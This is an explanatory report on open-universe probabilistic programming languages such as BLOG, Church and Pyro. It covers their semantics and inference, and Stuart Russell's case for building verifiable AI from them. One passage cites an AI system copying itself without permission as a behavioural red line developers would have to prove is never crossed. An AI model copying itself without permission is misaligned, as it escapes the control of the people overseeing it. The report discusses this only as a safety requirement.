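# Open-universe probabilistic programming languages as a foundation for assurable AI

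## What open-universe probabilistic programs are and why they are proposed for assurable AI

A probabilistic programming language is a language for describing random processes that could have produced data. An engineer writes a program that makes random choices, and separate software, called an inference engine, works out from observed data which choices probably produced them. An open-universe language also lets the program leave open which objects exist, for example how many aircraft produced the blips on a radar screen. Researchers designed the language BLOG for this purpose, while Church, Pyro and Gen support it by adding random choices to ordinary programming.

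Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the best-known AI textbook, wants to build AI systems out of such programs or something close to them. They are attractive because each part of a probabilistic program has a stated meaning, and so does the combination of the parts. This gives an engineer something definite to check, though it is harder to say how far the checking can go.

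### Counting people by their footsteps

Suppose a tenant wants to work out how many people live in the flat upstairs using only the sound of footsteps. A generative model describes step by step how the hidden facts and the sounds could have come about, with a probability for each step. Here, the first of two steps sets the number of residents at one, two, three or four, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In the second, each resident is walking about at nine in the evening with probability one half, independently of the others.

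The probabilities for the number of residents are the prior, which expresses what the tenant believes before listening. One evening the tenant hears exactly two people walking, which is the evidence. Inference combines the two into the posterior, the updated distribution for the number of residents. For each possible number, the tenant multiplies the prior probability by the chance of hearing exactly two walkers if that many people live there, then divides by the total of the products so that the results sum to one.

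| Residents | Prior | Chance of exactly two walkers | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.0375 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.1875. This total is called the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence under the model, summed over all the hidden possibilities.

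The posterior probability that there is at least one resident whom the tenant has not heard is 60 per cent. Astronomers similarly inferred an object without any direct sign of it when they used irregularities in the observations of Uranus to predict Neptune.

If the tenant hears two walkers again the next evening, the posterior probabilities of two, three and four residents become 4/13, 6/13 and 3/13. The tenant must have heard the same pair both times if there are two residents. The probability of this is 1/3 if there are three residents and 1/6 if there are four. Weighting these by the posterior gives a probability of exactly 1/2 that the pair is the same. The model can therefore assign probabilities both to how many people exist and to who is who, even though none of the residents is named.

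A pencil is enough for four cases. A realistic model has far too many possible worlds to list, and inference engines mostly approximate.

### What a closed universe rules out

The tenant's problem doesn't arise in most software, because the software starts from a list of the objects. Russell explains the difference using possible worlds in a review article, *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015). A possible world is a complete specification of which objects exist, what they are like and how they are related. A closed-universe language assumes that in every possible world, different names refer to different objects (the unique names assumption) and every object has a name (the domain closure assumption).

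In Russell's example, a system stores the facts that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill, and is asked how many children Bill has. A database, which is a closed universe, returns exactly two because it assumes that different names refer to different people (unique names) and that nobody exists beyond those mentioned (domain closure). In an open universe, the answer could be any number from one up, since "William" and "Junior" may be the same boy and Bill may have children nobody has mentioned. The tenant needed to drop domain closure to allow for a resident who had not been heard, and unique names to allow that Monday's walker and Tuesday's walker were the same person.

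Dropping the assumptions makes the set of possible worlds much larger. With two names and one relation that may or may not hold between any two objects, a closed universe has four ordered pairs of objects and therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds. An open universe with the same vocabulary has infinitely many, with different numbers of objects. A probability model has to distribute a total probability of one over all of them.

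Before open-universe languages, researchers could represent either objects or uncertainty, but not both. First-order logic can describe objects, their relations and general rules using phrases such as "for every", but it has no degrees of belief. Bayesian networks, which are graphs of variables with a table of probabilities for each, handle uncertainty but fix the list of variables in advance, a limitation Russell compares to that of Boolean circuits. He notes that the rules of chess take about one page in first-order logic but on the order of a hundred thousand pages in propositional logic, which has no objects and so needs separate statements for each piece, square and move. He argues that a short model is easier to learn from data. It is also easier to read, which matters if someone has to approve it.

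This freedom makes inference harder to compute. Russell wrote in the same article that general-purpose inference for these languages "remains too slow" and that most real applications need an algorithm tailored to the problem. A letter of reply in Communications of the ACM disputed this, citing statistical relational learning, a field Russell had left out, and the many efficient algorithms for models that combine logic and probability. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) gives one way to keep the reasoning finite. Under domain closure, one substitutes only the known names into the general rules. For an open universe, the paper adds generic names for unmentioned objects, and it needs only as many as there are levels in the deepest nesting of phrases like "for every" in the rules.

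### Russell's case for well-founded AI

Russell set out his proposal most directly for AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, which made him a senior fellow in 2022. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he called the AI he has in mind "well-founded", meaning that people can understand rigorously how the system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". He contrasted this with black-box deep learning, in which developers train very large neural networks without understanding how they work.

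The project, a collaboration with his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung, starts from the hypothesis that a general-purpose system must have knowledge and be able to reason with it. The programme's page on the project, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, gives the example of the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory. Its inventors relied on physics, because there weren't billions of earlier observatories of this kind to learn from. The plan is to combine expressive probabilistic programming languages, a theory of how to design agents from components, and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that software meets its specification.

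Russell has made two arguments, one about capability and one about assurance, and they have not held up equally well. In *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he thought it likely that within a decade AI would return from end-to-end deep learning to modular systems built on logic and probability, with neural networks connecting them to raw perception. He admitted that few shared this view. Some of his reasons were about performance. He argued that deep learning generalised poorly, needed far more data than a person does, and might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail. By January 2026 he was telling the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) about whole streets of driverless cars in San Francisco. Those cars are not clear evidence against him, since the essay had named the robotaxi company Waymo as an example of the modular approach.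 But the return he expected has not happened so far, and in his recent interviews he complains that nearly everyone is still pursuing one idea.

Another of the six reasons in the essay was the "rigor, transparency, and modularity" that come from being able to analyse a system as possessing knowledge and reasoning with it. This reason would hold even if neural networks outperformed every alternative, and it doesn't require people to write the whole model by hand. Russell compares such knowledge to science, which is modular and well defined but which people learned from data.

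Russell also argued for assurance in a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024). He said that safety researchers tend to accept AI systems as given and then try to make them safe, which he compared to trying to make an alien spaceship safe after it has landed. He would rather use probabilistic programming or a similar technology to build systems from "elements we understand that are composed in ways we understand", so that engineers can analyse the whole system as they do a nuclear power plant or an aeroplane. He imagined an aviation industry that bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the breeders have none because nobody knows how the birds work. In Russell's view, companies lack this evidence because of the technology they chose, and regulators should still require it.

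The comparison with aircraft is good, but Russell took it too far when he said that builders who did their job right would not have to test at all. Aircraft makers both analyse and test their designs. Russell seems to know this, because he cited the long endurance tests of aircraft engines as a model for AI, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), an outside summary of a January webinar.

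In his most recent statements, he is firm about the guarantee but says less about the technology that would supply it. In September 2026 he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that slowing AI development was the wrong way to think about the problem, and that a developer should have to show that a system has the necessary safety properties before releasing it, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must. When Handelsblatt asked him in January which new ideas might lead beyond today's models, he declined to say.

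Russell said more in an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster, ERR's *TI pioneer*. Today's AI trains circuits, he said, but people stopped wiring up circuits to do calculations and began writing programs as soon as general-purpose computers arrived. AI has returned to circuits because programs are hard to train. A small change usually breaks a program, whereas training works by many small changes that each improve the result a little. Russell would like to see programming languages robust enough to improve in this gradual way, and he thinks that older technology may yet turn out to be the right direction. The difficulty of training is the main obstacle, and it applies to programs of every kind. A podcast summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), reports that he called programs "massively more expressive" than circuits, but this expressiveness also has a drawback for assurance,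 because the more a language can express, the fewer questions about its programs an algorithm can settle.

The fellowship project has so far produced little on the languages. Of the five papers Schmidt Sciences lists, one is about inference in probabilistic programs. The others cover subjects that include coordination between agents, the theory of reinforcement learning and signs of look-ahead inside a chess-playing neural network. *SMCP3* (Lew, Matheos and colleagues, including Russell, 2023) automates the construction of sequential Monte Carlo samplers, which keep a population of weighted guesses about the hidden facts and revise them as data arrive. Such a sampler depends heavily on its proposal, the rule that suggests new guesses. With SMCP3, the engineer writes that rule as a separate probabilistic program, and the software generates the rest of the sampler. The code works with Gen,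 according to its description on Ecosyste.ms.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, connects this to safety in *SMCP3* (2023). It argues that an assistant that is unsure what people want should act cautiously and ask, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty. This is a sensible reason to want better samplers, but they are still a long way from the project's stated aim of a provably safe general-purpose system.

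### What assurance means, and four claims to check

To an engineer, assurance is justified confidence that a system will do a stated job under stated conditions. It starts with claims specific enough to be false. Each claim needs evidence, which may be a proof, a test, a measurement or a record of past use. The engineer must also be able to trace every requirement to the component that is supposed to meet it, and that component to the evidence that it does. This traceability lets the engineer find what to check again when a requirement changes or a part fails.

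Even the first step, defining safety, is awkward for general-purpose AI. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is fairly easy to define for an aeroplane: it should not touch the ground unless someone wants it to. A general AI system has countless uses and can do harm in just as many ways. He proposes a list of behavioural red lines, such as copying itself without permission, that developers would have to prove their systems never cross.

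With a probabilistic program, engineers can make claims about individual parts as well as the whole. Suppose a fire service used the footsteps program to decide how many people to search for, and required that it seldom underestimate. An engineer could trace that requirement to the line with the prior, the line that gives each resident an even chance of walking about, and the engine that does the arithmetic. A trained neural network is just as precise a mathematical object, but it does not come with a line about residents that an engineer could check against the requirement.

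Say the program reports a 60 per cent chance of three or more residents. For the fire service to rely on that figure, four things have to be true:

1. The program defines a proper probability model. The probabilities of all its possible worlds must sum to one. Had the engineer typed 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 for the number of residents, they would sum to 1.1, and the program would not stand for any distribution.
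2. The inference engine is correct. It has to compute the posterior that follows from the program and the evidence, or approach it in the long run. An engine with a bug that skipped the case of four residents would report 50 per cent, which looks no less plausible than 60.
3. This answer is accurate enough. A correct engine that works by random sampling can still stop too early. With 1,000 independent samples from the posterior, the standard error of the reported figure is about 1.5 percentage points; with 20 it is about 11.
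4. The model describes the world. One of the two walkers may have been a visitor, or the residents may be a couple who always come and go together.

The division into four is this report's, not Russell's, and it separates claims that need different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can settle whether a program defines a distribution and whether an engine computes the right posterior, at least for some programs and some engines. The accuracy of one answer depends on the particular run. Checking whether the model matches the world takes observation. The fire service would have to count the residents of some real flats, because reasoning about the code cannot reveal a visitor upstairs.

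## How BLOG defines worlds with unknown objects

The claim that a program defines a proper probability model is easiest to examine in BLOG, short for Bayesian logic. Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced the language in *BLOG*, and Brian Milch, then a student of Russell's at Berkeley, worked out its mathematics in his 2006 thesis. A BLOG model is a generative model of a whole possible world. Some of its steps add objects to the world, and others give those objects properties.

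### An urn with an unknown number of balls

An urn holds an unknown number of balls. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again, sometimes getting the colour wrong. We want to know how many balls there are and whether both draws picked the same one, just as the tenant wanted to know about the residents upstairs.

*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007), an excerpt from Milch's thesis, opens with this example. The version below is small enough to solve by hand. Its evidence and query lines use the later syntax found in *Swift* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2016), a paper on a compiler that makes BLOG programs run faster.

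```
1   type Color; type Ball; type Draw;
2   guaranteed Color Blue, Green;
3   guaranteed Draw Draw1, Draw2;
4   #Ball ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
5   random Color TrueColor(Ball b) ~ TabularCPD[[0.5, 0.5]]();
6   random Ball BallDrawn(Draw d) ~ Uniform({Ball b});
7   random Color ObsColor(Draw d)
      ~ TabularCPD[[0.8, 0.2], [0.2, 0.8]](TrueColor(BallDrawn(d)));
8   obs ObsColor(Draw1) = Blue;
9   obs ObsColor(Draw2) = Blue;
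10  query #{Ball b};
11  query BallDrawn(Draw1) = BallDrawn(Draw2);
```

Line 1 declares three types of object. Lines 2 and 3 list guaranteed objects, which exist in every possible world and are all distinct. No balls are guaranteed, so the engineer is making closed-universe assumptions only about the colours and the draws.

Line 4 is a number statement. It puts one, two or three balls into the world with equal probability.

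Lines 5 to 7 are dependency statements, and a model needs exactly one for each random function. A function here is a property or relation that has a value for each object, such as the true colour of a ball or the ball taken in a draw. Line 5 applies to every ball that line 4 creates, so the engineer writes it once, however many balls there are. Line 6 picks a ball uniformly from those that exist in that world. Line 7 gives the reading, with one row of probabilities for a blue ball and one for a green ball. In both cases, the reading is wrong with probability 0.2.

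Lines 8 and 9 are the evidence, and lines 10 and 11 are the queries. The first seven lines are the model, which an engineer can reuse with other evidence and queries. The order of the dependency statements doesn't matter. BLOG also lets the engineer enter known facts, such as which person made each draw.

Most earlier languages had no equivalent of line 4. As Milch and Russell (2007) explain in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, engineers usually worked around this by listing every ball that might exist and giving each one a property called Exists. The engineers then had to write the rest of the model so that nobody could draw a nonexistent ball.

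The queries can be answered by hand by considering whether both draws picked the same ball. If they did and the ball is blue, both readings are "blue" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the ball is green, both readings must be wrong to be "blue", which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Each colour has probability 0.5, so the chance of two "blue" readings from the same ball is 0.34. If the draws picked different balls, the readings are independent and the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With *n* balls in the urn, the draws pick the same ball with probability 1/*n*.

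| Balls | Prior | Chance of same ball | Chance of two "blue" readings | Product with prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.340 | 0.1133 | 0.372 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.295 | 0.0983 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.280 | 0.0933 | 0.306 |

The products sum to a marginal likelihood of 0.305. Before the readings, the chance that the same ball was drawn twice is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, or 0.611. Afterwards it is 0.611 × 0.34 / 0.305 = 0.681. Two matching readings are therefore weak evidence that the same ball was drawn twice, and so that the urn holds fewer balls. If the readings had disagreed, the chance that the urn held a single ball would have fallen to about 0.274, but not to zero, because one of the readings could be wrong.

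Milch's own urn has no upper limit on the number of balls. He draws the number from a Poisson distribution with mean 6, so the urn is empty about once in 400 times. Line 6 then has no ball to choose, and BLOG gives the draw the special value null. In the statement for the reading, Milch includes an explicit condition that the table of colour probabilities applies only if the draw is not null. Otherwise the reading is null by default.

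### Objects that generate other objects

In many problems, some objects produce others. For example, an aircraft produces blips on a radar screen, and it matters which aircraft produced which blip. BLOG represents these relationships with origin functions.

Russell's example in *Unifying Logic and Probability* is about burglar alarms in an earthquake zone. There are one to three geological fault regions, and each region has zero to four houses, with every number in each range equally likely.

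```
#Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3);
#House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4);
Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002);
Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.003);
Alarm(h) ~ CPT[...](Earthquake(FaultRegion(h)), Burglary(h));
```

The second line applies once to each region *r* that exists, and every house it creates has *r* as its FaultRegion. FaultRegion is the origin function, so its value is set when the house is created, with no further step to choose it. Bernoulli(0.002) means "true with probability 0.002". The last line looks up the alarm's probability in a table: 0.9 if there is both a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 for a burglary alone, 0.4 for an earthquake alone and 0.01 for neither.

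Russell reports that 317,680,374 possible worlds have a non-zero probability under this model. A house has four possible states, since it may or may not have a burglary and its alarm may or may not sound, so a region with *n* houses has 4ⁿ combinations of house states. Each region has between zero and four houses and either has an earthquake or doesn't, which gives 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 possibilities per region. Adding up the worlds with one, two and three regions gives 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374.

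The probability of any one of these worlds is the product of the probabilities of the choices that build it. Russell takes a world with two regions, no earthquakes and one house in each region, where only the second house has a burglary:

1/3 × 0.998 × 0.998 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.997 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0000397

The complete world also includes the alarms, which these seven factors leave out. If the alarm sounds at the burgled house (probability 0.8) and stays silent at the other (0.99), the world's probability is about 0.0000315, or one in 32,000.

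A single product gives a world's probability only if there is just one way to build that world. Suppose an engineer modelled the flat upstairs with one number statement that adds residents and another that adds visitors, and both simply created objects of type Person. A world with three people could come from three residents and no visitors, two and one, one and two, or none and three. Its probability would be the sum of four products, and in larger models the number of terms could grow very quickly.

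BLOG avoids this by building the origin into the identity of each object. The third house in region 2 is formally the object ⟨House, ⟨FaultRegion, ⟨Region, 2⟩⟩, 3⟩. Anyone who has the finished world can count the houses each region produced, and so recover every choice. BLOG also forbids two number statements for the same type from using the same set of origin functions, which excludes the residents and visitors as written above. Because the houses are numbered, a region with two houses, one of them burgled, counts as two worlds, one where house 1 is burgled and one where house 2 is. The total of 317,680,374 includes both.

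Milch's radar model uses two origin functions for blips, Source and Time. One number statement generates blips from each aircraft at each time step, with a probability that depends on the aircraft's position and velocity. Another adds false alarms, which have a time but no source. To infer which aircraft caused a blip, a user queries its Source. NET-VISA, a system for detecting nuclear tests in seismic data, has the same structure, with seismic events in place of aircraft.

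Radar evidence raises a problem that the urn example does not, because the blips have no names in the model. Milch and colleagues solved this problem with a probabilistic version of Skolemization, a technique from logic for naming something known only to exist.

### Why a well-formed model has exactly one distribution

Milch and colleagues proved that a BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution over possible worlds if its dependencies satisfy certain conditions, even when there is no limit on the number of objects. Russell calls a model that meets these conditions well-formed.

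For the fault-region model, simple arithmetic shows that the probabilities of all the worlds sum to one. If two worlds differ only in whether the last alarm sounds, their probabilities add up to the probability of all the choices before that alarm, because the probabilities of the alarm sounding and staying silent sum to one. Removing the other choices in the same way, back to the number of regions, leaves 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.

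This argument fails for some infinite models. If every aircraft has a position at every future time step, a single world contains infinitely many choices, and the product of their probabilities may be zero. We then have to assign probabilities to sets of worlds that agree on a finite number of choices, and extend these to a distribution over all worlds.

Both versions of the argument require an order in which every choice comes after the choices it depends on. No such order exists if the dependencies form a cycle. Suppose a model has two residents, and each walks with probability 0.9 if the other does and 0.1 if the other doesn't. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for both walking, 0.81 for neither, and 0.01 for each of the two worlds in which only one walks. The total is 1.64 instead of 1, so the model does not define a distribution.

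An endless chain of ancestors causes a different failure, in which more than one distribution satisfies the model. If each day's weather is a copy of the previous day's and there is no first day, the weather could be always sunny with probability 0.2 and always rainy otherwise, but that probability could equally be 0.7. Chains that run forward without end do not cause this problem. The radar model has infinitely many time steps, but it has a separate clause for time zero, so every trajectory has a beginning.

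BLOG's conditions apply to the dependencies active within a world, which can differ between worlds. This is context-specific dependence. For example, a reading from the urn depends on the colour of ball 2 only if that draw picked ball 2. In Milch's urn with no upper limit on the number of balls, a reading could depend on any of infinitely many balls, but in any one world it depends on the colour of at most one. Milch and Russell represent this with a contingent Bayesian network, a graph in which each arrow is labelled with the condition under which it is active.

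Milch's hurricane example shows why the conditions matter. A hurricane will hit two cities, A and B, in an unknown order. Damage in each city depends on how well that city prepared, and the second city decides how to prepare after seeing the damage in the first. The dependencies form a loop: preparation in A affects damage in A, which affects preparation in B, which affects damage in B, which affects preparation in A. But the arrow from A's damage to B's preparation is active only if the hurricane hits A first, and the arrow from B's damage to A's preparation is active only if it hits B first. The model is well-formed because both arrows are never active in the same world.

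The probability of each world is again a product. Suppose the hurricane hits A first (0.5), A is badly prepared (0.5) and suffers severe damage (0.8), and B then prepares well (0.9) and suffers only mild damage (0.8). This world has probability 0.144.

### Checking that a model is well-formed

Someone has to show that the conditions on a loop's arrows contradict each other. This is obvious for the hurricane model, but the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model.

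This is because BLOG can express arbitrary computations. An engineer could write a model in which one function simulates a computer program step by step, and two other functions depend on each other only at the step where that program halts. The model has a cycle if and only if the program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they halt.

An engineer can still use a cautious test that always finishes. Russell notes that some easily checked conditions on a model's text guarantee that it is well-formed. A simple way to rule out cycles and endless chains is to draw a node for each type and each random function, with arrows from everything a statement mentions to whatever it defines. In the fault-region model, arrows run from regions to houses and earthquakes, from houses to burglaries, and from these to alarms, but never back. Every chain of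 dependencies in a possible world follows arrows in this diagram, so if the diagram has no loops, no world can contain a cycle or an endless chain.

This test rejects some good models. It rejects the hurricane model because preparation and damage each depend on the other somewhere in the text, and the radar model because an aircraft's state depends on its own earlier state. A better test would accept the radar model by letting a function refer to itself as long as a whole-number argument, here the time, gets smaller at each step and cannot go below zero. The hurricane model would need a test that compares the conditions on the arrows. For assurance, I would accept false rejections, because they mean some rewriting for the engineer, while a false acceptance could leave a program with no meaning.

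Milch says that the formal results in his thesis apply only to discrete BLOG, which has no real numbers, although his inference engine accepts models that use them. The theorem as he proved it therefore doesn't cover the radar model, whose positions and velocities are continuous.

Another gap is in the basic distributions, such as TabularCPD, which Milch's system implements in Java code outside the BLOG language. The theorem assumes that each one returns probabilities that sum to one, gives no probability to objects that don't exist, and treats objects such as the balls interchangeably. Even if the code does all this, an engineer may use it wrongly. In the 2007 version, the engine did not check on loading a model that each distribution would receive the kind of argument it expected. A distribution that received the wrong kind could return null with probability one, and the engineer would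 then have a proper probability model that differed from the intended one.

### Markov logic networks and the reply to Russell

BLOG's generative form is one answer to a problem with early attempts to unify logic and probability, which attached probabilities directly to sentences. Such sentences usually do not determine a single distribution. For example, stating only that each of two residents walks about with probability one half does not determine whether they always walk together, never do, or walk independently.

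In a Markov logic network, an engineer or a learning algorithm attaches a weight to each logical formula. A world's score is a product of factors, one for each instance of a formula that holds in it, and the weights determine the factors. Dividing each score by the total for all worlds gives probabilities, so for a finite set of worlds they sum to one even if the formulas refer to each other in circles. One advantage is that an engineer can easily state that if one person likes another, the feeling is probably mutual, which is awkward to express in BLOG without creating a cycle.

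The difficulty is that the same weights can mean different things in worlds of different sizes. Milch and Russell demonstrate this with researchers who submit papers to a conference. One researcher in five is brilliant. Brilliant researchers have 80 per cent of their papers accepted and the others 30 per cent. Suppose a weight-based model learns from data with exactly one paper per researcher. It might arrive at these weights for each pair of a researcher and a paper:

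| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Not brilliant | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

With one paper, the probability that the researcher is brilliant is 0.2, as it should be. If there are two papers and both outcomes are unknown, the table applies twice, so the totals become 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.8² = 0.64. The probability of brilliance falls to 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. With five papers it would be about 0.001, even though the only new information about the researcher is the number of papers.

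In a directed model, the kind BLOG defines, the probability stays at 0.2. Each paper's probabilities of acceptance and rejection sum to one whether or not the author is brilliant, so a paper with an unknown outcome has no effect. Russell argued more generally in his survey that weights trained with one number of objects do not carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change a Markov logic network's prediction by any amount.

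Pedro Domingos, Kristian Kersting, Raymond Mooney and Jude Shavlik, who work on statistical relational learning, called this incorrect in a letter to Communications of the ACM. They argued that Markov logic networks include first-order Bayesian networks as a special case, so they cannot have a problem that those networks avoid. They also wrote that Markov logic networks and their variants can handle uncertainty about which objects exist. Two much earlier languages, PRISM and Independent Choice Logic, can handle an unknown number of objects, they said.

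The researchers' example partly supports the letter. If the weight-based model has one table with 0.2 and 0.8 for brilliance and another with the acceptance probabilities, it returns 0.2 for any number of papers. Markov logic networks can therefore represent the right model. But both sets of weights fit the one-paper data equally well, so a learning algorithm would need training data with varied numbers of papers to identify the set that generalises.

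I think the letter's claim about what these networks can express and Russell's claim about what can happen when they learn are both correct. Russell's matters more for assurance. We can tell from a BLOG model's structure alone that an unobserved paper cannot affect the answer if nothing else depends on it. To establish this for a weight-based model, someone has to examine the particular weights.

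Russell did not return to this question in his published response, but he did answer the letter's claim that there are many efficient algorithms for general inference and for learning the structure of models. He wrote that this would be excellent news for computer science if true, because these problems include the halting problem. This is a good reply if the claim covers every model that such languages can express, but a weaker one if it covers only the models people actually write, since an algorithm can be fast on those without solving the general problem.

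## How Church, Pyro and Gen turn ordinary programs into probability models

A model in Church, Pyro or Gen is an ordinary program with functions, loops and data structures, whereas a BLOG model declares what a possible world may contain. The program defines a probability distribution over its possible runs. The record of all the random choices in one run is called a trace, and it corresponds to a possible world in BLOG.

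### Traces and their densities

Russell's example in *Unifying Logic and Probability* is a program that rolls three six-sided dice. In a simplified notation, with evidence and a query added, it looks like this:

```
a = roll("first die")
b = roll("second die")
c = roll("third die")
observe(a + b + c == 13)
query(b is even)
```

A trace of this program lists three results. There are 216 possible traces, and each has probability 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216. The evidence rules out every trace whose sum is not 13, which leaves 21:

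| Second die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with sum 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The second die is even in 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 of these traces, so the answer is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. It is more than half because a higher second die leaves more ways for the other two dice to make up the total, and each even number is one higher than the odd number before it.

An inference engine could estimate this by running the program many times and keeping only the runs that total 13. It would discard about nine runs in ten, and far more in a model with detailed evidence. Most engines therefore search for good traces, scoring each one by its density.

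Zaiser, Czenszak and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Computation for Efficient Programmable Inference in Probabilistic Programs*, describe the standard way to compute it. The engine replays the program, but at each random choice it looks up the recorded value instead of drawing a new one, and multiplies a running product by the probability of that value. The urn from the BLOG example can be written as a program like this:

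```
n = sample("n", uniform(1, 2, 3))
for i in 1..n:
    colour[i] = sample("colour i", uniform(blue, green))
for d in 1..2:
    ball = sample("drawn d", uniform(1..n))
    sample("reading d", noisy(colour[ball]))
```

Suppose a trace has two balls, the first blue and the second green, and both draws pick ball 1. The replay goes as follows.

| Choice | Recorded value | Probability | Running product |
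|---|---|---|---|
| n | 2 | 1/3 | 0.3333 |
| colour 1 | blue | 1/2 | 0.1667 |
| colour 2 | green | 1/2 | 0.0833 |
| drawn 1 | ball 1 | 1/2 | 0.0417 |
| reading 1 | blue | 0.8 | 0.0333 |
| drawn 2 | ball 1 | 1/2 | 0.0167 |
| reading 2 | blue | 0.8 | 0.0133 |

If the second draw had picked the green ball, the last factor would have been 0.2 and the density 0.0033. The program has 90 traces in which both readings are "blue". Their densities add up to 0.305, the same marginal likelihood as in the BLOG version.

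The replay involves no randomness, so repeating the calculation always gives the same number. For a continuous choice, such as a weight or a position, the factor is the height of the density curve at the recorded value, and this height can be greater than one.

A trace with three balls would contain an extra colour, so the set of choices varies between traces of this program. In *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) treat a trace as a map from variables to values and build the textbook around two languages. The first has no recursion, and each of its programs has a fixed, finite set of random variables, so a compiler can turn it into a graph like a Bayesian network. The second has recursion and allows the set of variables to change from run to run, as in the urn program. Inference methods for the second language have to generate samples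 by running the program repeatedly.

### Church and memoisation

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2008) added random procedures to Scheme, a small dialect of the programming language Lisp. The simplest is `flip`, which tosses a coin. Engineers can combine random procedures as freely as any others, and a procedure can call itself. For example, a procedure that creates a resident and then calls itself with probability one half produces one resident half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on with no maximum.

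Church conditions a program with `query`, a procedure that takes an expression and a condition and samples from the runs in which the condition holds. For example, if a program flips two fair coins and the condition is that at least one lands heads, both are heads with probability 1/3. Goodman and colleagues could define `query` in a few lines of Church that evaluate the expression, test the condition, and start again if it fails. For larger models they used MCMC, the random walk over traces. The engine picks one random choice, proposes a new value, updates whatever depends on it, and accepts or rejects the new trace. If the new value makes the program take the other branch of an "if", some choices disappear from the trace and new ones appear. The acceptance rule has to account for the probabilities of both the removed and the added choices.

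Each call to a random procedure in an ordinary program is a new event, which causes trouble when the program is used as a probability model. For example, the expression `(= (flip) (flip))` is true only half the time. Russell points out that for the same reason f(1) = f(1) can be false in a probabilistic program, whereas in BLOG it is true by definition.

Suppose an engineer defines `(walking 'ann)` as a coin flip and asks for the probability that Ann is walking, given that Ann is walking. The answer is one half, because the evidence and the query each flip a separate coin. Church solves this with a memoisation procedure called `mem`. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2015) describes how `mem` turns any function into a version that always returns the same value for the same arguments. Wrapping the definition in `mem` fixes whether Ann is walking for the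 whole run, so the answer becomes one.

Languages that extend logic programming don't need `mem`. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (De Raedt and Kimmig, 2013) describes languages in which a statement such as heads(1) is either true or false in each possible world, however often the rules refer to it. A missing `mem` is a worry for assurance because Ann's state can then differ each time the program refers to it, even though the program still defines a proper distribution and runs without an error message.

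Memoisation also lets a program describe infinitely many facts. A memoised function for rain has a value for every day, but the engine draws only the values that a run uses.

Goodman and colleagues went further with a procedure that sometimes returns an earlier value and sometimes draws a new one. The more often a value has come up, the more likely it is to be returned again. They used the procedure to sort people into an unknown number of classes. With their setting, the second person joins the first one's class with probability 1/2, and the third starts a new class with probability 1/3. In their example, Alice and Bob are blond, Jim is not, and the query is whether Alice and Bob belong to the same class. If the share of blonds in each class is equally likely to be anything from zero to one, these observations raise the probability that they do from 1/2 to 8/15.

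Each new class in that program gets its identity from `gensym`, a procedure that returns a different value on every call. Church can therefore identify an object by something other than its position in a list.

The MCMC algorithm in Church's first implementation did not yet support programs that used `mem`, though Goodman and colleagues thought this support would be straightforward to add. They also wrote that the system was not efficient enough for typical machine learning. Church has had most of its influence through later languages, such as Venture and Anglican.

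### Pyro and variational inference

Uber's AI laboratory released Pyro in 2017. A Pyro model is a Python function in which each random choice has a name, as in `pyro.sample("weight", Normal(70, 10))`. The names become the keys of the trace. The engineer enters evidence by attaching an observed value to a named choice.

Pyro combines probabilistic programming with deep learning. It is built on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, so a Pyro model can contain neural networks. PyTorch can also automatically calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect a result. Van de Meent and colleagues argue that tools of this kind largely set off the rapid progress of deep learning, and that probabilistic programming could do the same for probabilistic models.

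Pyro's main inference method is variational inference, which treats finding the posterior as a fitting problem. The engineer writes a second program, called the guide, that makes the same hidden choices as the model but has adjustable parameters. The engine adjusts these parameters to bring the guide's distribution as close as possible to the posterior.

The engine can't measure the guide's distance from the unknown posterior, so it maximises a score called the evidence lower bound. The score is the average, over traces the guide might produce, of the logarithm of the model's density (with the evidence included) minus the logarithm of the guide's density.

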